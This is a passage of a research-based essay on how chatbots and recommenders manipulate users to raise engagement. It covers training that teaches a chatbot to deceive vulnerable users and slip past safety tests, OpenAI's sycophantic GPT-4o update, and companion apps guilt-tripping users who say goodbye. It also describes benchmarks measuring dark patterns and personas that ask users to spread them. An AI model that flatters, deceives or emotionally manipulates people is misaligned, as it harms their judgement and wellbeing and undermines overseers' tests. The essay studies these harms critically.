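In another simulation, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared how users' preferences changed under a recommender with how they changed when users saw random items, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. A system trained on long-term engagement drove preferences towards a single point, and a short-sighted one did so to a lesser extent. The researchers then penalised a recommender for moving preferences away from a set of changes they considered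 safe, and it avoided manipulative behaviour while still getting engagement.

All three results come from simulations in which the researchers wrote the rule for how users change. They show that a learning algorithm can find and use such a rule, but not that real people follow one. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence of this kind occurs in practice. The *Nature* experiment on X's feed later found that an algorithmic ranking shifted some real users' political opinions, but found no evidence that it did so because this raised engagement.

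Kasirzadeh and Evans define a recommender as exploiting user tampering if its choices differ from those it would have learned if recommendations had no effect on people's tastes. Researchers can create that condition only in a simulation.

### A chatbot that singled out two users in a hundred

A chatbot has more information to use than a feed does, because people tell it about themselves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. Each round of training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and training continued until the ratings stopped improving.

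| Setting | What pleased the simulated users | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Lie about the booking, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on trying something risky, such as smoking | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
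| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations. Harmful replies emerged within a few rounds of training, which is not very surprising when every user rewards them. In a further experiment with the therapy setting, the researchers had nearly all users reward sensible advice and as few as 2 per cent reward encouragement.

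The chatbot learned to encourage the 2 per cent of users who were vulnerable while giving everyone else proper advice. If it had treated everyone alike, it could have pleased that 2 per cent only by annoying the other 98 per cent. It told the two groups apart using clues in the conversations. These clues were fairly blunt, since the vulnerable users came with descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when the researchers no longer told the model that these users were gullible.

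An ordinary safety check could easily miss this. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the trained models often scored about the same as the original. The model trained with a group of users of whom 2 per cent were vulnerable showed no difference from the original.

The attempted remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training often worked better. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had gone through, but the chatbot began to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

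Williams and colleagues also let the model write out its reasoning before it replied, and it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning can be a poor guide to what a model is doing, so this may not be how the model reached its answer. But the finding does mean that a reassuring explanation is weak evidence of good behaviour.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers concede that some of the ratings were unrealistic. Their argument requires only that a few real users reward bad advice and that a model can recognise them, and both seem plausible. The experiment provides less evidence about slow influence of the kind in Leo's example. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the chatbots were not noticeably more harmful than with one or two.

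### Learning from real users' hearts and complaints

Meta has trained a chatbot on approval from real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the hearts that people can give to replies from Meta's general assistant, Meta AI. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. They trained a reward model to predict which replies would get one, using a million replies, a tenth of which had hearts. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active in the second week.

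They then trained three versions of the chatbot, rewarding each for helpfulness and safety but giving a predicted heart a different weight in each. They compared the versions in an A/B test, using at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (baseline) | None (baseline) | 0.72% |
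| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent increase means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The chatbot also became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Han and colleagues summarise the result as an increase in hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but their detailed results show both scores falling. The reward model also tended to give justified refusals lower scores and was poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones.

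People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot learned to end conversations, and the version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye several times in a row to a user who had typed nonsense. Chai's signal is also a stand-in for satisfaction, but it counts the last reply in a conversation as a failure, so it would push a chatbot to prolong conversations.

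*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* proposes training chatbots on their conversations with users. One method rewrites an unsatisfactory reply using the user's follow-up message, such as a complaint that the answer was too long. The other uses a reward model that is given the user's long-term history. Chatbots trained with either method followed instructions and adapted to individuals better than the comparison models did.

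Developers can learn much more about what a user wanted from a written complaint than from a heart reaction, so training on written feedback could produce chatbots that serve people better. But a reward tailored to each person's history would also make it easier to learn which people respond to flattery. Williams and colleagues point out that failed personalisation can look just like a hidden harmful behaviour that only certain users trigger.

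### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users so heavily that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later investigated the episode for the New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

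OpenAI A/B tested several candidate versions, including one that staff called HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that, according to four employees, users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success at the company. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, recalled that tracking usage had been controversial in early 2023, when some colleagues did not see why it mattered whether people used the product.

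OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model in what it informally calls a "vibe check". The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH did too much to keep conversations going and gave too much praise. Three employees told the Times that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI gives a milder account, in which some testers felt that the model was slightly off but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The company's published rules for the model discouraged sycophancy, but its release checks included no specific test for it. OpenAI decided to release the update on the strength of good test results, despite the testers' unease.

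The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI changed the model's written instructions late on Sunday to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

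The previous version, from late March, was also too flattering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had the problem. But the March version was better at maths, science and coding than its predecessors, and the company did not want to lose those gains, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Withdrawing HH therefore removed the worst of the flattery but not all of it.

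OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. On 2 May it described the release as "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results looked good.

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company builds ChatGPT to help users reach their goals, and that it tracks whether they return because this shows that the product is "useful enough to come back to". That is often a sensible reading of return visits, and Kleinberg's model of the impulsive and considered selves gives it some support. But people also came back more often to HH. OpenAI needed to distinguish a more useful chatbot from a more flattering one, and it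 could not do so from the return rate.

Approval ratings encouraged flattery in training, and OpenAI then chose the most flattering candidate for release partly because users preferred it and returned more often. Nothing in these accounts suggests that OpenAI wanted the model to flatter users, but it deliberately trusted these measures over its testers.

The effects on users are harder to judge. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and some families have sued. But a count of cases found by reporters doesn't measure how common such crises are, and HH itself was available for only a few days.

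In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It was less validating and pushed back more against delusions, but some users found it cold. In October, Turley told employees that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. The target doesn't require flattery, but it gives OpenAI a reason to want a more flattering chatbot.

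### What flattery does to people

Flattery matters more if it affects people's judgement as well as their mood. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans that tested whether it does.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute that a Reddit forum had judged to be their fault, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people chose a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

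| Experiment | Effect of flattery on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the tone of the reply | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, varying the supposed author | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | +25% | −10% |

In the live chat, these effects were about one point and half a point on seven-point scales. Using a warm tone instead of a machine-like one made no detectable difference to either outcome, nor did telling people that the reply came from a human. So making a chatbot sound less friendly or labelling it clearly as AI would probably not help much.

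People also liked the flattering model more. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants in the live chat rated its replies 9 per cent higher for quality and trusted it 8 to 9 per cent more. They also rated themselves 13 per cent more likely to use it again for similar questions, but nobody checked whether they did.

Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that participants found the flattering and critical chatbots equally objective. One explanation is that chatbots seldom tell users outright that they are right. When one user described pretending to a girlfriend to have been unemployed for two years, a model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a "genuine desire to understand" the relationship, which sounds more like analysis than praise.

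The comparison in the live experiment probably makes flattery look more powerful than it is. The other chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the gap between the groups may come from people who backed down under criticism. Backing down is also not always the right thing to do in a real dispute.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied 1,364 people over three weeks. Participants discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, while a control group used none. Those with the flattering chatbot felt more certain of their views than those with the challenging one, but not measurably more certain than those with the neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single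 flattering conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more than a neutral conversation did. The two teams asked different questions, but these results fit the suspicion that criticism accounts for part of what Cheng and colleagues found.

In the three-week study, people felt more understood by the flattering chatbot than by the neutral one, and this feeling grew over time even though the chatbot remembered nothing from earlier sessions. They also rated their satisfaction with their real social lives slightly lower, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, though they spent no less time with other people. Their satisfaction seems to have been lower because the chatbot made them feel almost as understood as their friends and family did.

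Evidence is mixed on whether flattery from chatbots leads users to rate themselves more favourably against the average person. Ibrahim and colleagues did not find this effect, but *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three other experiments that did. Participants in those experiments also saw flattering chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

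When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot without labels, 54.6 per cent said the flattering one was the one they most wanted to continue with. They tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, whereas those who picked the challenging chatbot tended to say it gave the most objective advice. Many people apparently want something other than flattery, at least when they can compare. But a thumbs-up button records a user's reaction to one reply, when flattery is most pleasant, and cannot detect a small loss of satisfaction with friends over three weeks.

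### How much chatbots flatter

Cheng and colleagues also measured how often 11 widely used models took the user's side. The models came from seven developers and included GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. Overall, they affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. The figure appears to mean percentage points, because the human rate was zero for one set of questions.

That set consisted of 2,000 Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of them. The researchers had asked only for a verdict, and random guessing would have produced about the same rate, so this result alone can't separate flattery from poor judgement. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's behaviour at a rate about 48 percentage points above the human rate of 39 per cent. The models also endorsed the user's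 behaviour in 47 per cent of their clear responses to statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

The figures for general advice and harmful acts exclude replies that took no clear position. For general advice, the typical model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of 3,027 questions, so the high rate of agreement describes a minority of replies. However, the researchers found the same pattern when they counted the excluded replies in various ways.

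Cheng and colleagues ran these tests between March and August 2025. Developers have released several generations of models since then, so the results are only a baseline for the chatbots of late 2026. Sycophancy is also not hard to reduce. Stanford reports that the team could make models less sycophantic by modifying them, and that even telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical.

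The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained passed the standard tests while encouraging drug use in a few simulated users, so tests of newer models should look beyond average scores. The researchers could see the problem because they measured the chatbot's behaviour towards vulnerable users separately. Testers could do something similar with a commercial chatbot by asking for the same advice first as someone confident and then as someone who seems desperate for approval.

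## How chatbots discourage leaving and build attachment

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before leaving, as they usually would to a friend. A farewell lets the software respond before the user leaves, an opportunity a feed never has. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companion apps respond to these farewells.

They first checked how often people say goodbye. In three sets of chat records, between 11 and 23 per cent of conversations contained a farewell. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one, and the share passed half in some of the longest.

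The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with each chatbot and said it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies per app and sorted them by hand. Across five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies used at least one of six tactics to keep the user talking.

| Tactic | What the reply does | Share of manipulative replies |
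|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts the chatbot | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | Demands an answer to a question | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | 16% |
| Coercive restraint | Describes holding the user back, for example by the arm | 13% |
| Ignoring the farewell | Carries on as if the user had said nothing | 3% |

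The tactics' shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some replies used more than one. PolyBuzz used them most often, in reply to 59 per cent of farewells, followed by Talkie (57), Replika (31), Character.AI (26.5) and Chai (13.5). The sixth app, Flourish, used none in reply to 200 farewells. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to serve a social purpose as well as its shareholders.

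These rates apply to farewells, and most conversations don't include one. If people say goodbye in about 12 per cent of conversations, as they did in two of the three sets of records, they would get a manipulative reply in roughly 4 per cent of all conversations. Heavy users would get more, since long conversations are more likely to end with a goodbye.

### Does it work?

De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments with more than 3,300 American adults. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then had to say goodbye. The chatbot answered with a plain goodbye or one of five tactics to discourage leaving, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies from an imaginary app and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

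| Reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Coercive restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The paper's headline claim that manipulative farewells raise engagement "by up to 14×" refers to the number of messages users sent after the chatbot wrote that it wanted to say one more thing. The increase looks large because hardly anyone writes again after a plain goodbye. Time spent rose about sixfold, which came to less than a minute and a half.

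People stayed because the hint made them curious or because some of the other replies made them angry enough to answer back, not because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had written again after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite about it, and one reassured the chatbot that it had "been more than enough". In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship.

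Pleading and arm-grabbing made people want to quit the app and warn others about it. The hint, which was the most effective tactic, had no measurable effect on either, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that tested all five tactics and tracked whether users quit would therefore drop the crude ones and keep the hint.

The experiments are limited because the researchers told participants to say goodbye, and some may have been happy to go on. The researchers also did not follow participants for long enough to see whether such replies affect how often people return.

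The source of the tactics is less clear. Flourish's chatbot used none of them, and De Freitas and colleagues take this as evidence that a company's aims shape its chatbot's behaviour. But several of the other apps offer fictional characters, often written by users, and possessive lovers are common in fiction, so some of the tactics may come from the characters. Engagement training alone doesn't seem to explain the tactics either. Chai had trained reward models to predict whether users would keep writing, yet it had the lowest rate of the five apps that used the tactics, though it may have changed its methods since it described them in 2023.

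In 2025, Character.AI warned people deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared", according to *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Somebody at the company chose or approved this standard account-page message, unlike a sentence that a model generates on the spot.

### Companions over months

The experiments lasted minutes, but some people talk to the same companion for a year or more. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot as young adults. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats. Some used companion apps, and others used general assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

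Several of the chatbots wrote as if they needed looking after. When one student said he was tired of studying, his companion chatbot replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He stopped venting and asked what was worrying it. Another participant's AI boyfriend picked fights and blocked her. She used up her free daily messages winning it back and then had to pay for more.

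A Character.AI chatbot threatened suicide when a woman tried to break up with it. A user had based the chatbot on a book character with a mental illness, so the threat may owe more to the story than to the company's intentions. It still frightened her enough to put her off AI relationships.

Chen and Hiniker propose the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" for the product's benefit at the user's expense. Older examples include buttons that make people feel guilty for declining an offer. The term is useful because it separates tricks such as hidden charges from pressure that works through people's decency, as when someone comforts a sad companion chatbot the way a good partner would.

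Sixteen people are enough to establish that such behaviour occurs on a range of products, but not how common it is. The researchers recruited through online communities and approached people who had posted about their AI relationships, and participants chose which excerpts to share. Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions "are designed to hold onto their users", which goes further than their evidence, because they could see what the software wrote but not what the companies intended or optimised for.

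Some users in the same interviews found comfort in their chatbots. One woman felt lonely while travelling and sent her chatbot companion a photo of where she was. It recommended a nearby restaurant and claimed to have eaten there on a business trip. She knew it had made up the trip, but she no longer felt alone.

People may use a chatbot compulsively even if it does nothing to discourage them from leaving. Shen and colleagues analysed 334 Reddit entries describing addictive chatbot use, either the writer's own or someone else's, and traced much of it to how easily users could get exactly what they wanted. Some users were absorbed in role-play, some in a companion, and others kept asking one question after another. A chatbot that says goodbye warmly would do little to help someone who stays up until three because the story is going just as she likes.

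Claims of love or consciousness are also associated with longer conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined chat logs from people whose conversations had fed delusions, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Conversations also tended to last longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These are correlations, and people who want a romance probably both invite romantic messages and keep chatting to get more of them.

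### Teasers and unprompted messages

General assistants rarely beg, but they often end a reply with an offer to do something else. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, includes this habit in a catalogue of 37 dark patterns that could appear in chatbots. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, compiled it by collecting patterns from earlier research on websites, games and robots and asking which could apply to chatbots. They sorted the results into five groups:

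- collecting and keeping personal data, for example by using chats for training unless the user objects
- misleading people, for example about whether a chatbot can act as a therapist
- prolonging use at the expense of the user's autonomy
- faking social and emotional connection
- pressing people to spend money

The catalogue lists patterns to look for but doesn't measure how often they occur. It describes their effects on users as hypothetical. One of its 37 patterns is targeting people at vulnerable moments, but it reports no evidence that companies do this deliberately. It also includes patterns whether or not anyone intended them. Hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, are one example, and it is hard to see how a company gains from most of them.

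Follow-up offers are a more plausible case. Joshi and colleagues report that ChatGPT and Claude frequently end replies with questions or suggested next steps, and that ChatGPT has also used teasers such as "If you want, I'll tell you what it is". This closely resembles the hint that worked so well in De Freitas's experiments. Nobody has published a comparable test of teasers in ChatGPT, so their effect on the length of real conversations is unknown.

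Some follow-ups help the user rather than just prolong the conversation. If someone asks how to fix a leaking tap, it is helpful for the chatbot to offer a list of tools, and it may need to ask what type of tap it is. A teaser withholds something the chatbot could have included, so the user has to send another message to find out whether it was worth having.

ChatGPT sometimes suggests a break after a long session, but the design of this reminder can encourage people to continue. In the version that Joshi and colleagues reproduce, "keep chatting" is a large black button, while the option to leave is small plain text reading "This was helpful".

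Other messages arrive when the user isn't talking to the chatbot. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants went to visit her human boyfriend and got notifications from her AI companion asking why she was with someone else. Business Insider reported in July 2025 that Meta was training its AI characters to message people first, within 14 days of a conversation in which the person had sent at least five messages. If the person ignored the first message, the character would not send another. This limit makes the practice much less of a nuisance, but the messages are still meant to bring people back.

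### How benchmarks score chatbots

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, a standard set of tests that researchers run on many models. It has 660 prompts, written with a language model's help and meant to provoke six kinds of dark pattern. The researchers put each prompt once to 14 models and had three of those models judge all the answers. A model's score is the share of its answers that contain the pattern being tested.

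On average, 48 per cent of answers showed the behaviour being tested, but this figure includes harmful answers, such as writing misinformation on request, which have little to do with steering the user. In the "user retention" category the figure was 77 per cent, ranging from 41 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97 per cent for Meta's Llama 3 70B. The category's name is misleading, because it covers attempts to build a sense of friendship with the user, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is. No prompt tests what happens when someone tries to leave during a long conversation.

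All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier. The prompts were designed to elicit bad behaviour, so the scores don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use. The researchers tested the models without the private instructions that companies add to their products.

Later benchmarks fix some of these problems. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tested four models with 368 prompts based on psychological theory and on what users had written about their companions. It scored each answer as reinforcing companionship, maintaining boundaries or neutral, so a model gets credit for saying kindly that it is a program. Reinforcing answers were much more common in all four models.

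*CompanionBench* (2026) tries to distinguish real support from a show of warmth, using simulated people who reveal more about themselves only if the chatbot behaves in certain ways. Models built for role-play ranked near the bottom, although they were the most immersive. *CoMPASS* (2026) simulates a user who withdraws from other people and becomes almost totally dependent on the chatbot. The scenario is deliberately extreme so that people who disagree about companionship in general can still agree on what a bad answer looks like.

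The broadest test so far is *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), which ran ten recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, through six-turn conversations with simulated adults and teenagers. For each criterion, it ran three scenarios with both age groups on all ten models, a total of 60 conversations.

| Behaviour to avoid | Conversations that avoided it |
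|---|---|
| Inviting the user to continue or come back | 1.7% |
| Pet names and terms of endearment | 13.3% |
| Encouraging social isolation | 23.3% |
| Excessive flattery | 36.7% |

The first figure means that only one of 60 conversations passed. The criterion may be partly responsible for such a low rate, since it might count a closing line such as "let me know how it goes" as a failure. The simulated users also put pressure on the models. One complained about a sister's unhelpful advice and pressed Gemini 3.7 Flash on whether it understood her better. After saying that it lacked human empathy, the model eventually described itself as a more responsive outlet than "a flawed human conversation".

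Human experts agreed with the automated judge in 83 per cent of the cases where several of them had rated the same conversation. They were less sure that the example conversations properly tested a criterion, saying yes in 20 of 33 assessments. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also found large differences between models. Claude Sonnet 5 avoided harmful behaviour in about 60 per cent of the tests of emotional dependence, compared with an average of 35 per cent, so the failures are not inevitable.

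A chatbot's behaviour also depends on its instructions. ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails* reports that in an earlier test, HumaneBench, 15 models behaved acceptably under normal conditions, but 67 per cent of them turned harmful after a simple prompt to disregard people's interests. A company that builds an app on somebody else's model can therefore change the model's behaviour substantially with a few lines of text.

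Users are poor at spotting these tactics as they happen. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that used scripted dark patterns. Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80 per cent never flagged a manipulative one. Brief warnings at the right moment cut the share of steered recommendations that people followed from 72 to 54 per cent, but did not make people better at spotting the tactics.

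### What trials have found about users

Only studies of people can show whether what chatbots write harms them, because benchmarks measure only the writing. Surveys are a poor guide to harm because lonely people are more likely to seek out a companion. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users twice and linked sustained companionship with a chatbot to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. Following the same people over time helps, but something else in their lives could still have caused both the companionship and the lower well-being.

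There is respectable evidence that companion chatbots benefit users. De Freitas and colleagues found in earlier work that talking to one for 15 minutes a day for a week eased loneliness, largely because people felt heard. *CoMPASS* cites two other studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3 per cent said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group, but even a small chance that Replika had this effect matters a great deal.

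Longer randomised trials have been less encouraging. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day for 21 days or played word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people.

In the best-known trial, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks in 2025. They randomly varied whether people typed or spoke to it, how expressive its voice was, and whether the conversations were personal. By the end, participants on average felt slightly less lonely but spent less time with other people. Those who used the chatbot most were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it.

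The trial can't show that heavy use causes loneliness, though that last result gets quoted as evidence that it does. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. Everyone used a chatbot, so there was also no comparison group that went the four weeks without one.

In trials with 3,532 people, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking" while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Over a month, people came to like the relationship-seeking versions less, yet showed growing signs of attachment to them. Psychologists who study addiction make the same distinction between wanting something and liking it. The conversations brought no lasting improvement in people's psychological or social health.

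If that result holds up, it is a serious problem for companies that treat return visits as proof of value. In Kleinberg's model, a return visit is a considered choice, but it may not be for someone who keeps wanting a chatbot's company while enjoying it less.

In a 2026 trial on romance, Jiang and colleagues found that, for some groups, investing in an AI companion took time and energy away from relationships with people, according to Chen and Hiniker. Overall, the trials suggest that companions give the average user some short-term relief but little lasting benefit. Harm seems to fall on a minority. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment, which would be 1.5 million people among a billion users.

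### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. The backlash showed that some of these people were organised. Fortune (2025) reported that some users compared the colder new model to an "overworked secretary". OpenAI apologised and within days brought GPT-4o back for paying customers, which Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* called "a strategic retreat".

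OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Campaigners had organised petitions and posted under the hashtag #keep4o. Some described losing a friend or partner. *CoMPASS* cites a study of an online community for people with AI partners that found grief among members when a model changed.

Flattery can't be the only explanation for this loyalty. Some people had built their work around GPT-4o and lost access without warning, which would annoy users of any software. Others preferred its writing. Claude also had devoted users. Less than two weeks before GPT-5 came out, people held a mock funeral for a retired version of Claude, with a "resurrection ritual".

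GPT-4o stayed in service for another six months because people were attached to it, so the campaign raises the question of whether a chatbot's habits can serve the model itself. This could happen without the model wanting anything. Companies tend to keep the versions that users like, so a model that inspires attachment will last longer, just as the outer loop in Krueger's simulation favoured recommenders that changed their users. A companion app's plea to stay more simply benefits the company, which gets the extra messages, while the model gains nothing from them unless someone uses the conversation for training.

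### Personas that spread

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a September 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Adele Lopez collected Reddit accounts whose owners posted on behalf of a chatbot persona. The persona had usually emerged in conversations with GPT-4o in spring 2025. It typically had a name, claimed to have woken up, and often wrote about spirals and recursion. The user would come to see it as a partner.

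Some of these users then helped the persona spread. They posted "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots, and saved texts that would let them restore it if a conversation ended or a model changed. Others set up online communities or campaigned for AI rights. Together, these activities resembled recruitment, although no person had planned them as a whole.

The model may have been continuing a story rather than trying to preserve and copy itself. Language models learn from a lot of fiction about machines that become conscious, and a model inclined to agree with its user will go along with someone who hopes to find a mind inside it. If the user asks what the newly conscious being wants, the model will probably answer as such a character would in a novel, by saying that it wants to survive and find others like itself.

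Selection could then spread some personas without any intent on their part. Chatbots produce an enormous number of personas, and most vanish when the user closes the window. One that happens to ask its user to post a prompt online may reappear elsewhere, much as a chain letter spreads because it includes instructions to copy it. Lopez's word "parasitic" fits this account as well as the more dramatic one in which personas plan their spread, because a parasite doesn't need a plan.

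Lopez's evidence can't show which of these explanations is right. She found the personas through public posts, so she was bound to find the ones that got people to post. A better approach would be to adapt Carroll and colleagues' test for intent. Researchers could give the same model to users who can spread its words and users who plainly can't, and see whether it asks for help only when help is possible. A model that was just telling a story would probably treat both groups the same.

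## Users as unpaid labour and training data

Some products get useful work from people who use them for another purpose. Chai's users came to chat, but by writing back or leaving they also labelled the chatbot's messages for its reward model. The best-documented case is older and involves CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites once required people to type.

### How reCAPTCHA got people to transcribe books

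A CAPTCHA is a test meant to be easy for a person and hard for a computer. Websites use it to keep out software that would otherwise open fake accounts or buy up concert tickets. Luis von Ahn, a computer scientist who helped develop the first ones in 2000, was pleased at first by how far they had spread. Then he worked out that people were typing about 200 million a day at ten seconds each, which came to some 500,000 hours a day, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *reCaptcha* (2009). He looked for a way to use that time.

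Libraries and companies were then scanning old books, and text-recognition software could not read about a fifth of the words in older, faded print. Von Ahn's team sent those words to people who were taking CAPTCHAs. The difficulty was that a test needs a known answer, and nobody had one for these words. Von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues (2008), in *reCAPTCHA*, explain how they got round this by showing two words at once:

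1. Two text-recognition programs read a scanned page. If they disagree about a word, or it isn't in the dictionary, the system treats it as unknown.
2. The system distorts the unknown word and shows it beside a "control" word that it already knows, in random order.
3. If the visitor types the control word correctly, the system lets her through and records her other answer as a guess.
4. The system shows the unknown word to more people. Each person's guess counts as one vote and each program's as half a vote, and an answer needs at least 2.5 votes.

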